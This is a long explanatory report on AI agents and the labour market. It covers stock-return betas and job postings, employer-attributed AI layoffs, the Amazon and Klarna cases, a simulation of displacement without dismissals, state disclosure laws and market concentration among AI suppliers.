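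For hiring, they used postings collected by the data company Lightcast. They matched employers to listed parent companies and kept those with at least eight postings a month in 2024. This left 1,784 companies with 34.8 million postings between January 2022 and July 2026, about 18% of Lightcast's American total. Posting growth over six months is

g = 100 × [ln(1 + A) − ln(1 + B)]

where A is average monthly postings over the next six months and B is the average over the last three. A company that goes from 300 postings a month to 285 has a growth of about −5.1, or roughly −5%.

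### Slower posting growth at exposed companies

A beta one standard deviation higher predicts 2.11% lower posting growth over the next six months, after adjusting for industry, month and nine company characteristics such as size, profits and recent share performance. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.7% to 3.5%. The estimate is 3.20% over nine months and too small to distinguish from zero over three months.

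Exposure to agents predicts job postings better than exposure to AI in general. Borri and colleagues also calculated a broad AI beta from total tokens, spending and user numbers. When they included both betas, only the agentic one predicted lower growth in job postings. A beta calculated from tokens in responses that did not end in a tool call had no clear relation to hiring.

They then studied the release of Claude Code 2.0 on September 29, 2025. They fixed each company's beta at its value three days before the release, so that later share prices could not affect it, and compared postings from October onwards with those from July to September. A beta one standard deviation higher predicted 4.73% lower growth in postings over six months (interval about 1.6% to 7.8%). Adding the broad AI beta reduced the estimate to 4.15%, or 82 fewer postings out of 2,006 over six months at a company with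 the average 334 a month.

The next table shows how the six-month estimate after the release differs by type of job, with the broad AI beta included.

| Type of posting | That type | Comparison postings | Is the difference significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior title | −0.4% | −4.5% | Yes |
| Six or more years' experience | +1.5% | −4.9% | Yes |
| Expects use of AI tools | −0.2% | −5.2% | Only at the 10% level |
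| Junior title | −5.0% | −3.7% | No |
| At most one year's experience | −3.3% | −3.5% | No |

Senior postings largely escaped the decline, but junior postings did not clearly fall more than mid-level ones. Senior and junior titles each make up only about a tenth of postings, so most of the decline in "non-senior" postings was in mid-level jobs. In the payroll data, by contrast, the shortfall is among the youngest workers.

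Advertised wages did not fall at the more exposed companies. This is weak evidence about demand for any particular job, because average advertised pay rises when a company advertises fewer low-paid jobs.

### Investors' beliefs and actual use

Share prices reflect investors' beliefs about agents, which may be wrong. Investors may also expect a company to profit from selling agents, or the chips that run them, rather than from using agents in its own work, and a beta cannot distinguish these cases.

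Borri and colleagues test the betas against companies' own disclosures. A company with a beta one standard deviation higher is 1.39 percentage points more likely to mention agents in its regulatory filings over the next six months, compared with an average of 5.5%. Its managers are 1.46 points more likely to mention agents on calls with investors. The betas therefore contain only a little information about agents. In the filings test, the beta and the date together explain less than 1% of the variation in whether companies mention agents. Companies can also mention agents without using them, and a company whose shares rise on news about AI has a reason to talk about it.

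The pattern across industries and occupations gives more reason to doubt that agents caused the decline. Among technology and telecommunications companies, where one would expect agents to affect hiring first, the estimates are small and insignificant. The largest effect is in health care. After the release, the estimated decline was 2.7% for sales and office jobs and 2.8% for production, transport and warehouse jobs, even though agents that work through a browser or a database can't do physical work. Borri and colleagues see the breadth of the decline as a sign that the effect is widespread, but it is at least as consistent with a cause that slowed all hiring at these companies.

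Standard occupational exposure scores also did not explain which postings declined. Those scores may not accurately reflect what agents can do, but they should still distinguish office work from warehouse work.

### Companies in trouble

A struggling company may lose both market value and vacancies, which could create a false link between share prices and hiring. A steady fall in its shares would not create this link, because it lowers α, not β. If the shares fall mainly in weeks when agent use grows quickly, β becomes negative, and the study then predicts faster growth in postings.

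It is harder to dismiss the possibility that investors welcomed cost-cutting plans at certain companies, and that those companies' shares rose in the same weeks as agent use only by coincidence. The plans would then explain the fall in job postings. To address this risk, Borri and colleagues fixed the betas before the release and checked whether hiring already differed by then. They found no statistically significant difference in any month from January 2024 until the release.

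This is helpful but not conclusive, because single-month estimates are noisy. The October 2025 estimate is −2.2%, plus or minus about four points. If earlier months were as noisy, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. The release also came on the same date for every company, so the method cannot separate its effect from those of other events that autumn, such as the federal shutdown. The decline was already significant over October and November, when agentic tokens were still less than 12% of OpenRouter's total, so for the release to have caused it, companies would have had to react very quickly or in anticipation.

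The raw averages also fit poorly with an effect that increases with exposure. Borri and colleagues sorted companies into four equal groups by their beta before the release. Nine months later, postings had grown by 7.1% in the least exposed group and fallen by 0.5%, 1.6% and 1.3% in the other three. Most of the gap comes from unusually strong hiring at the least exposed companies, whereas an effect proportional to exposure should have lowered growth from each group to the next. These averages do not adjust for industry or company characteristics, but adjusting for them hardly changes the main estimate, so those differences are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

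### Twenty-six weeks of data

Shares move for many reasons, and 26 weeks are too few to average them out. Suppose a company's shares typically move by 5% a week for reasons unrelated to the market or to agents. The standard error of their estimated response to a one-standard-deviation rise in token growth is then about

5% / √26 ≈ 1%

The average response in health care, the most negative of the ten industries, is only −0.47%. Many individual betas must therefore be largely noise.

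Random noise of this kind normally makes a real relationship look weaker, so it counts in the study's favour. Coincidences that affect many companies at once are a more serious problem. If token growth happened to be high in weeks with good news for exporters, exporters would get high betas, and anything that later slowed their hiring would look like an effect of agents.

The six months before the release are a particularly risky period for this because they include the jump and fall in OpenRouter's agentic tokens in May and June 2025, which a few large customers may have caused. Investors had little reason to react to one marketplace's customers, so those swings may be a poor measure of how exposed other companies were to agents.

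Borri and colleagues repeated the analysis with windows from 20 to 34 weeks, and the six-month estimates stayed between 1.5% and 2.3%. These windows mostly contain the same weeks, so the test shows that the exact length does not matter, but it cannot show whether the period was typical. A more useful check uses models that account for other common influences on share prices. The most demanding of these models lowers the estimate to 1.46%, which is still significant.

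The main analysis covers a short period. Its 12,038 observations amount to about seven starting months per company, and the six-month periods that follow them overlap so much that only two are fully separate. The standard errors account for correlation between months at the same company but not between companies in the same month, so the results may be less certain than they appear.

Exposure to agents that run on closed models predicts lower growth in job postings, but exposure to agents on open-weight models does not, even though open-weight models accounted for 65% of agentic tokens in the main analysis. The reason is unclear. Companies may use closed models for the work that matters most to investors, or the closed-model series may have happened to move with some other factor.

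### From postings to jobs

Even if the estimates are right, the effect on employment would be small at first. A company with 10,000 employees that replaces 1.5% of them each month hires 150 people a month, or 900 in six months. If each posting leads to one hire, 4.73% fewer postings would mean about 43 fewer hires over those six months, or 0.4% of the workforce. The 2.11% estimate would mean 19 fewer hires, or 0.2%.

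Such a reduction would accumulate if it continued for years, but nine months of data cannot show whether it will. Some of the decline in postings may also reflect fewer resignations, which would not mean fewer jobs at the company.

### Anthropic's own workforce

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company where agents are widespread and junior hiring has fallen. According to 华尔街见闻, juniors fell from 27% of its technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% of its technical staff to 14%. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

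These shares fell while Anthropic tripled in size in a year. If its technical staff also tripled, a department of 100 people with 21 juniors would have become one of 300 with 42, doubling the number of juniors. In that case, junior staff grew more slowly than the rest of the department, but the company did not replace the juniors it had.

Managers' answers are more direct evidence than a share price because they describe decisions the managers made. But a company that becomes rich and famous can also attract more experienced applicants, which would reduce the junior share even if agents had no effect. Anthropic kept its support staff small partly by outsourcing service requests, so people at other companies did some of that work.

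Wilmers and colleagues also compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not. The adopters added much more code after adopting, and the company was no more likely to delete or reverse code written by agents than code written by people. The researchers acknowledge that engineers did not adopt agents at random times. An engineer about to start a large project has more reason to adopt one, and would write more code anyway.

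According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), the Guardian quoted outside researchers who questioned the motives behind Anthropic's report and its framing, because the company was preparing to list on the stock market. Anthropic benefits if investors believe its agents can do the work of employees, so it would be useful to have the same figures from companies that buy agents rather than sell them.

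### What the six-month lead is worth

The agentic beta predicts average job postings over the following six months. The middle of that period is only three months away, so the beta gives less warning than "six months" suggests. Payroll employment may change later than postings do, which would lengthen the warning, but nobody has measured by how much.

The beta is also a weak predictor of what any one company will do. After the Claude Code release, it alone explained about 0.9% of the variation in posting growth between companies. If two companies were picked at random, the one with the higher beta would have the lower posting growth about 53 times in 100, assuming that both measures follow roughly bell-shaped distributions. A forecaster could do better by comparing hundreds of companies at once, because individual differences would partly cancel out.

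Such a comparison would still not predict national hiring, because the betas show only which companies are likely to post fewer jobs than others. Total postings could still rise or fall. For a forecast of total employment, the study is at most a reason to put slightly more weight on a decline in non-senior hiring.

Nobody has yet used the betas to forecast job postings in advance. The controls leave out each company's earlier posting growth, an obvious alternative predictor that is available without OpenRouter's proprietary data. A fair test would publish the betas for December 2026 now and check in July 2027 whether they predicted postings better than past postings did.

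## Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Some companies name AI as the reason when they announce job cuts, so these cuts can be counted without inferring the cause from payrolls or share prices. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs at their former employers' expense, has counted 214,218 such cuts in the United States since 2023, as Alexis (2026) reports in *AI-related job cuts resurge in November*. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026. Both counts rely on employers' statements, and employers have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role.

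### From announcement to statistic

Challenger counts announced corporate layoffs using mass-layoff data from state labour departments, according to the exchange operator CME Group. Challenger sorts the cuts by the reason the employer gives, such as a closing, restructuring, economic conditions or, since 2023, AI. The category therefore depends on how the employer describes the cuts. If an insurer replaced 500 claims clerks with AI agents and announced "a simpler structure", the cuts would probably count as restructuring.

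Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman also counts only layoffs that a company announced and linked to AI. Challenger's total through October was about 193,000, some 15,000 below Goldman's, so the two evidently classify some announcements differently.

Announced layoffs are also only plans, and CME Group cautions that Challenger's report does not distinguish cuts scheduled for the near future from later ones. In November 2026, for example, employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, more than 16 times October's figure. Much of the increase may come from Procter & Gamble, the Ohio-based household-goods maker, which said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030 as part of an automation effort. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November and employers in Ohio announced 15,790, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger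 Report*, so Procter & Gamble probably accounts for most of both totals. If 15,000 jobs disappeared evenly over four years, the company would lose about 310 a month, but the report would count all of them in November. Much of the automation may also involve factory equipment, not AI agents.

The monthly counts vary widely. Employers attributed 142 job cuts to AI in December 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026), then 38,579 in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. A few large announcements can cause swings like these, so neither the low autumn counts nor the November jump is good evidence of a trend.

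Over longer periods the increase is clearer. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. AI's share of all announced cuts rose even faster, from under 5% to 21%, but partly because other cuts fell, above all in government. If employers had announced as many cuts in total as in 2025, AI's share would have been about 12%:

142,393 ÷ 1,170,821 ≈ 0.12

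### Four days of ordinary layoffs

American employers laid off or discharged 1.7 million people in September 2026 and 1.6 million in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026). Goldman's count covers 42 months, so with 1.65 million as an ordinary month:

208,000 ÷ 42 ≈ 4,950 AI-attributed cuts a month

4,950 ÷ 1,650,000 ≈ 0.3% of layoffs

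At the autumn's pace, employers lay off 208,000 people about every four days. The share is higher for 2026 alone, as Challenger's figures in the next table show.

| Period | AI-attributed cuts | Share of announced cuts | Relative to 1.65 million layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% | 2.3% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% | 0.08% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% | 1.3% |
| Monthly average, January–November 2026 | 12,945 | 21% | 0.8% |

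The last two columns differ so much because most layoffs never appear in a corporate announcement. Some headlines contradict each other because they use different columns. For 2025, *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives AI's share as 4.5% of announced cuts, while the technology site Gizmodo puts it below 1% of all job losses.

The official total is the better measure of whether AI is causing a wave of layoffs, and it shows that AI is not. It is less useful for judging lasting damage. Employers hired 5.4 million people in October, so many ordinary layoffs only move workers from one employer to another. But if AI removed the same kind of job everywhere, 5,000 dismissed clerks could find it much harder to get back into work than 5,000 builders whose project had ended.

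### Reasons to blame AI

Blaming layoffs on AI looks better than admitting to weak sales or over-hiring. In a January 2026 briefing, the consultancy Oxford Economics said it suspects that some firms do this to please investors, but it did not estimate how many. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, told Fortune about research on an older version of the practice, in which companies announced layoffs, saw their share prices rise and never made the cuts. Investors eventually noticed, and share prices stopped rising after such announcements.

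Employers attributed 54,836 job cuts to AI in 2025 but only 7,908 to tariffs, in a year of large tariff increases. This gives some support to the suspicion that employers overstate AI's role in layoffs. Economists quoted in Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts* think that tariffs, over-hiring during the pandemic and the pursuit of profit caused many of the cuts that firms attributed to AI. Companies may also avoid blaming tariffs because that would mean criticising the government. The comparison casts doubt on the AI figure but cannot show how much of it is wrong.

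A firm may also cut jobs to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said in April 2026 that the money for these roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the jobs. Goldman's tracker puts companies' AI-related investment at more than $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, so other budgets are under pressure. AI causes these layoffs, but they are not displacement, because the remaining staff do the work or it goes undone, and no agent takes it over.

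Other firms cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do. Cappelli advises reading past the headline of an announcement, because the company often says only that it expects AI to cover the work. Procter & Gamble's plan runs to 2030, so at least part of it must depend on automation that is not yet in place. Firms have both overestimated and underestimated their own future use of AI.

### Displacement that stays out of the count

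A company that cuts jobs because of AI may prefer not to say so, since customers and remaining staff may resent it and a vaguer explanation is always available. Employers attributed 133,611 job cuts to restructuring in 2025, more than twice as many as to AI. A firm that reorganises its work around agents could accurately describe the resulting cuts as restructuring.

A larger omission is that neither Challenger nor Goldman counts jobs that firms leave unfilled, whether through a hiring freeze or by not replacing people who leave. Both would therefore miss the hires that some of Anthropic's managers said they had not made because of AI, and the shortfall in employment among young workers in exposed occupations, which comes from slower hiring.

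Goldman has used a model to estimate the whole effect, and in June it put AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. That is more than twice the monthly average of Goldman's count since 2023, but slightly below the pace of Challenger's count this year. The estimate depends on separating AI from everything else that affects hiring, so it is no more reliable than the occupational comparisons that have the same difficulty.

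Counts of layoffs attributed to AI also leave out contractors. When a company gives its agents work that it used to buy from an outside firm, it lays off none of its own staff. The supplier may cut staff, but it would probably cite the lost contract, not AI, as the reason. Epoch AI's survey found workers using AI for tasks that they used to hand to coworkers or contractors, but it does not show how many of those coworkers and contractors lost work as a result.

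The timing of layoffs may obscure AI's role more in future. Joseph Briggs of Goldman finds that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If they do so again, a firm could truthfully cite economic conditions for cuts that agents had made possible a year earlier.

### Amazon and Klarna

Amazon's explanation for its job cuts changed within months. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees that AI would let the company do some jobs with fewer people. In October, Amazon cut 14,000 jobs, and Jassy told investors that the decision was about the company's culture, and not really about money or, for the time being, AI. In January 2026 Amazon announced another 16,000 cuts.

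An analyst would attribute Amazon's October cuts to AI based on the June message, but not based on the October explanation. Both statements could be true if Amazon was removing layers of management in October and expected AI to reduce other jobs later. Amazon could also have been trying to present the same decision favorably each time. In neither statement did Amazon identify a task that agents had taken over from the 14,000 people, so the case is weak evidence of displacement however the cuts are labeled.

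In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI was handling two thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time human agents. Outside suppliers employed many of the people who did this work, so Klarna could buy less of it without announcing a layoff. The company had also stopped most hiring in 2023. Its own workforce shrank from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, largely because it did not replace people who left.

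In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service. The company began recruiting people for customer service again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept its AI assistant, however, and reported late that year that the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 people.

The rehiring shows that Klarna had cut too far, but AI may still have done some of the work. Klarna had an interest in telling both parts of the story, first because it was preparing to sell shares and later because it wanted to reassure customers. Klarna itself calculated the figure of 700 by converting chats into jobs, and the figure may be too high if the assistant mostly took the easy questions. Even so, this is a more convincing case of displacement than Amazon's, and almost none of it came through announced layoffs.

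### Evidence that AI did the work

A credible layoff plan must name the work that AI changes, according to Challenger and the job-postings company Lightcast in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). That is a sensible minimum, but a company can name the work and still be wrong about who does it. Five facts would make its case much stronger.

1. The agent was already doing the work before the cut. Logs should show, for example, that it had settled most invoices for several months.
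2. The amount of work held steady or grew. If invoices fell by a third along with the clerks, lost business is the simpler explanation.
3. The cuts fell on the people whose tasks the agent took over. A cut of 10% in every department looks like a budget decision.
4. The work did not move to contractors, another country or colleagues' evenings, and the company did not refill the posts within a year or so.
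5. Errors, complaints and delays did not rise enough to cancel the saving.

Klarna's announcement meets the first test according to the company's own figures, but Klarna's later account of service quality raises doubts about the fifth. Amazon's public statements meet none of the tests. Outsiders can sometimes check the third and fourth tests using job postings and professional profiles, but checking the first requires records that companies seldom publish.

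Oxford Economics argues that if AI were replacing labour at scale, output per worker across the economy should be growing faster, and generally it is not. This is evidence against mass replacement, but it cannot show whether AI really caused the layoffs that employers attribute to it. Even if AI had taken over all the work of 208,000 laid-off workers, output per worker across some 160 million payroll jobs would be only about 0.13% higher after three and a half years, which is far too little to notice.

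### Displacement with no dismissals

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) clarifies the limits of layoff counts by simulating a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. It uses a search-and-matching model, the standard kind for studying unemployment, in which workers need time to find openings and firms need time to fill them.

The market has 300 people and 25 firms. In each period some workers leave their jobs, firms decide whether to add or cut positions, and applicants compete for the openings. A person makes roughly one application at a time, while each unplaced AI applies to five firms. The firm hires the cheapest applicant who is good enough, and a person wins any tie on cost. A firm dismisses a person for an AI only if the saving over 12 periods exceeds the cost of firing:

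(w − c) × 12 > F

where w is the human wage, c the cost of the AI per period and F the firing cost, which is 2 in the main version. With the wage set to 1, an AI that costs 0.7 saves 0.3 × 12 = 3.6, so the firm dismisses the person. One that costs 0.9 saves only 1.2, and the person stays.

Fofanah ran each version 30 times, with and without AI applicants. The table gives the average differences that AI made.

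| Cost of AI relative to human wage | Dismissals per run | Fewer people employed | Rise in unemployment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 22 | 12.2 | 4.1 |
| 80% | 22 | 20.9 | 7.0 |
| 90% | 0 | 22.4 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 27.7 | 9.2 |

When AI costs as much as a person, firms lay off nobody, so a count of AI layoffs in this market would stay at zero. Yet this is when unemployment rises the most, because people still leave their jobs for ordinary reasons and firms fill many of the openings with AI. In an invoice office, for example, an agent would replace a clerk only after the clerk resigned.

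In the model, cheaper AI raises unemployment less because it also lets firms grow. When AI costs 70% of the human wage, firms expand from 250 positions to 312, and people fill some of the new ones. When AI costs the same as a human, firms expand only to 277. The benefit depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. AI at 70% of the wage raises unemployment by 7.2 points in the version where customers respond least, and has almost no effect in the version where they respond most.

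The model also shows that a layoff count can overstate job losses even if employers label every layoff correctly. When AI costs 70% of the wage, firms lay off about 22 people per run, but most of them are working again by the end, and total human employment is only 12.2 lower.

Fofanah states that the model's parameters are stylised and "put no numbers on real markets." In the model, the supply of AI applicants is practically unlimited and wages are fixed, so people cannot accept lower pay to compete and employers cannot bid for scarce skills. The result that AI displaces people at equal cost depends on assumptions like these, though it still holds when each AI makes only one application per period. The simulation shows that displacement without dismissals is logically possible and how it could happen, but only hiring data can show whether it is happening.

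### Making employers disclose

In March 2025, New York became the first state to ask employers filing notice of a mass layoff whether technological innovation or automation was a reason. Employers that answer yes must name the technology, such as AI. By early 2026, about 160 companies had filed notices, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, and none had answered yes.

If New York's share of 2025's AI-attributed job cuts had matched its 6% share of American jobs, employers there would have blamed AI for about 3,300. That estimate is rough, because the technology companies behind many of these cuts are concentrated on the West Coast, but it is still strikingly higher than the zero reported on official forms. Firms may exaggerate AI's role to investors and drop the claim on the form, or they may fear publicity or lawsuits and leave the box unchecked even when it applies. The forms do not show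 which explanation is right, so the empty boxes are poor evidence that AI has displaced nobody in New York.

By December 2026, three states required employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). A California law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30 and which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* expresses doubt that employers will admit AI's role. The law does not change the size thresholds, the 60-day notice period or the penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Small layoffs and unfilled vacancies therefore remain outside it. Because so many technology companies are based in California,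 the first year of notices there will be a better test of disclosure than New York's.

A second New York measure, the AI Labor Information Act, would go further by requiring private businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices. These reports could reveal unfilled vacancies. Both houses passed the bill in June 2026, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet made a decision on it as of September 4.

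Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they left unfilled. In August 2026, the sponsors of New York's act still called it the first of its kind in the nation in the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), which suggests that the federal bill had not become law.

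Asking about unfilled positions would close the largest gap in the layoff counts, but managers would still have to judge how many people their firms would have hired without AI. Goldschlag proposes putting similar questions in the official survey of job openings. Statistical agencies keep each firm's answers confidential, so employers would have less reason than in a public notice to overstate AI's role to impress investors or to hide that an agent took over the work.

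## Whether the market for agents is consolidating

A market consolidates when a few suppliers take a growing share of it by winning customers, buying rivals or outlasting them. If only a handful of companies still sold agents, that might mean agents had become ordinary business software, but it might also mean that investors had stopped funding new suppliers or that customers were losing interest.

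Whether the market is consolidating depends on what one counts. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski found in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) that concentration among model developers on OpenRouter fell by 26% measured in tokens but rose by 72% measured in dollars between January 2024 and April 2026.

### The index and its thresholds

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares:

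HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration runs from near 0, when there are many small suppliers, to 10,000, when there is only one. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same value, so an index of 2,500 is equivalent to four equal-sized suppliers.

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, gives shares for the market in which businesses connect their own software to a model. Anthropic has 32%, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%:

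32² + 25² + 20² = 1,024 + 625 + 400 = 2,049

Other suppliers share the remaining 23%. They add almost nothing to the index if they are all tiny, and about 409 points if one has just under 20% and another has 3%. The index is therefore between roughly 2,050 and 2,460, which is what a market of four or five equal-sized suppliers would produce.

Besanson's market is highly concentrated under the current American merger guidelines, but not under the 2010 guidelines, which set the line at 2,500. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission replaced those guidelines in December 2023 and lowered the line to 1,800, where it had been from 1982 to 2010, according to *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (September 2026), a study of concentration in blockchain tokens. That study treats 1,800 as the current line, as does Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, an August paper on the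 AI supply chain.

The agencies use the line to judge mergers. A merger between suppliers with market shares of a% and b% raises the index by 2ab, so if a supplier with 32% bought one with 2%, the index would rise by 128 points. In a highly concentrated market, the agencies presume that a merger that raises the index by more than 100 points harms competition. A high index without a merger is weaker evidence of a problem, because a supplier can also gain share by offering a better or cheaper product.

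The shares in this example match those in a mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, so they may be older than Besanson's April 2026 date suggests. Menlo is a venture capital firm with a large investment in Anthropic, and it benefits if buyers believe that Anthropic leads. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which also surveys corporate buyers, has invested in OpenAI. Both firms' figures may be accurate, but they need support from a source with no stake in the result.

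### A fall from 4,558 to 2,086

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, fell for suppliers of model access from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,650 in the third quarter of 2024, 2,290 in early 2025 and 2,086 in early 2026. Du uses the 2010 US merger guidelines, under which the market appears to move from "highly" to "moderately" concentrated around the end of 2024. Under the lower threshold in force since December 2023, the market has been highly concentrated throughout.

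The threshold does not affect the fall itself, from the equivalent of 2.2 equal suppliers to 4.8. OpenAI's loss of share explains all of it. Du puts the company's share at 65% at the start and 34% at the end, which lowers the index by

65² − 34² = 4,225 − 1,156 = 3,069

The whole index fell by only 2,472 points, so the other suppliers together became more concentrated, adding about 600 points to it. The market went from a near-monopoly to one with several large suppliers, though the four largest still had 81% of it in 2026, down from about 95%.

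Du had no data on each supplier's sales and estimated the shares from indirect evidence. The direction of the change is believable, since OpenAI had few serious competitors in early 2023, but the exact values are uncertain.

### Concentration at each layer

The agent in the invoice office depends on five layers of suppliers. Chips and cloud data centres supply the computing power, and a developer supplies the model. An agent platform connects the model to the company's records and controls what it may do, and an application gives the clerk a screen for using it. One layer can consolidate without the others doing so.

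Most of the figures below come from Akimitsu. The figure for programming tools is a minimum, calculated from Besanson's estimate that Anthropic's Claude Code has 54% of that market.

| Layer | Market | HHI | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Machines that print the most advanced chips | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Chips | Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory | 8,100 | 1.2 |
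| Chips | High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud | Cloud infrastructure | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Models | Usage on OpenRouter, July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Agent platforms | No published shares | – | – |
| Applications | AI programming tools | at least 2,916 | at most 3.4 |

The chip markets are by far the most concentrated, but this is not a sign that agents are spreading, because ASML was the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines before companies began buying agents. These markets have not consolidated, since consolidation is a change in concentration and they were always concentrated.

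Chip supply could still limit how far agents spread. Akimitsu shows that a rise in an input's price raises a product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost, so if a metal makes up 1% of a chip's cost and its price doubles, the chip costs about 1% more. But if the metal is unavailable, nobody can make the chip. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium and banned exports of it to the United States in 2024, so the main risk is a shortage rather than a higher price.

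Agent platforms are the most important layer for this question, but they have the least data. Amazon made its AgentCore platform generally available in October 2025. Microsoft released a public preview of its identity system for agents a month later, and Google combined two products into its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in April 2026. Three companies already have 63% of the cloud market, and customers have a reason to run their agents in the cloud that holds their records. The platform market may therefore become about as concentrated as the cloud market, but nobody has published the market shares needed to check this.

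The leading application has already changed at least once. Okta, which manages employees' logins, describes three generations of workplace AI since 2022. It says GitHub Copilot led early because it was the first to suggest code as programmers typed. Claude Code, which now leads by Besanson's figure, launched only in May 2025.

### Tokens, dollars and countries

There are enough data on the model layer to compare several ways of counting. Akimitsu's figure of 1,149 comes from usage shares on OpenRouter on July 20, 2026, when the largest developer had 19% and no other reached 16%. The figure is slightly too low because Akimitsu does not square the shares of developers that OpenRouter groups as "other."

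Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski also had access to OpenRouter's spending records. The token-based index for developers fell from 1,509 to 1,117, close to Akimitsu's figure, but the index based on spending rose from 1,996 to 3,436. An index that high means the largest developer received between 34% and 59% of the spending.

The two measures differ because developers charge very different prices. Suppose one expensive developer sells 20% of all tokens and eight cheap ones sell 10% each at a seventh of the price. The index in tokens is

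20² + 8 × 10² = 1,200

The expensive developer receives about 63.6% of the money and each of the others about 4.5%, so the index based on spending is about 4,200. In April 2026, open-weight models accounted for 48% of OpenRouter's tokens but only 15% of spending.

| What is counted | HHI | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | about 490 | 20 |
| OpenRouter tokens, by developer, April 2026 | 1,117 | 9.0 |
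| OpenRouter requests, by developer, April 2026 | 1,565 | 6.4 |
| Du's estimated shares, early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |
| OpenRouter dollars, by developer, April 2026 | 3,436 | 2.9 |
| Frontier models released in 2026 to July, by country | 5,539 | 1.8 |

The index for countries is high because China and the United States dominate. It is based on only 23 models, but calculating it from usage gives nearly the same result. Chinese developers had about 66% of OpenRouter's usage in July and American developers had 33%, which gives an index of about 5,445.

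Dollars best measure which developers can afford to train the next model, but tokens are better for judging how easily customers could do without any one developer, since they reflect how much work already runs on alternatives. The rise in dollar concentration is less certain than its present level. OpenRouter handled only 11.4 billion tokens in the first week of 2024, compared with 15.6 trillion in the last week of the data, so a few customers could have determined the starting value.

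The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* gives a much higher figure. Even if the two companies split the 89% equally, the index would be about 3,960. But the 89% covers only start-ups, so it leaves out Google and Microsoft, which compete with both companies for the same customers.

### Companies that pay for both leaders

Ramp's records show which AI suppliers its business customers pay. The last column below gives Ramp's figure for January and calculated figures for April and August.

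| Month | Pay Anthropic | Pay OpenAI | Pay both |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% | – |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% | 16% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | about 23% |
| August 2026 | 43.8% | 39.8% | at least 28% |

The October figures are from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) and the January ones from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. For April, Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52% of firms paying either company paid both. If x is the share of firms that pay at least one of them, then

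34.4 + 32.3 = x + 0.52x

so x is about 44% and the share paying both is about 23%. In August, the two shares added up to 83.6%, but only about 56% of Ramp's customers paid for any AI at all. At least 28% must therefore have paid both.

These percentages count a firm that spends $20 a month with OpenAI and $20,000 with Anthropic once for each company. They are therefore not market shares and cannot be used to calculate an HHI.

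Buying from two or more competing suppliers, which economists call multihoming, weakens each supplier's hold on its customers because they can immediately shift work between accounts. The share of the two companies' combined customers that buy from both rose from 41% in January to 52% in April, and was at least half in August. In January, Ramp had suggested that firms might be trying out a second supplier before choosing one, which would have caused this share to shrink.

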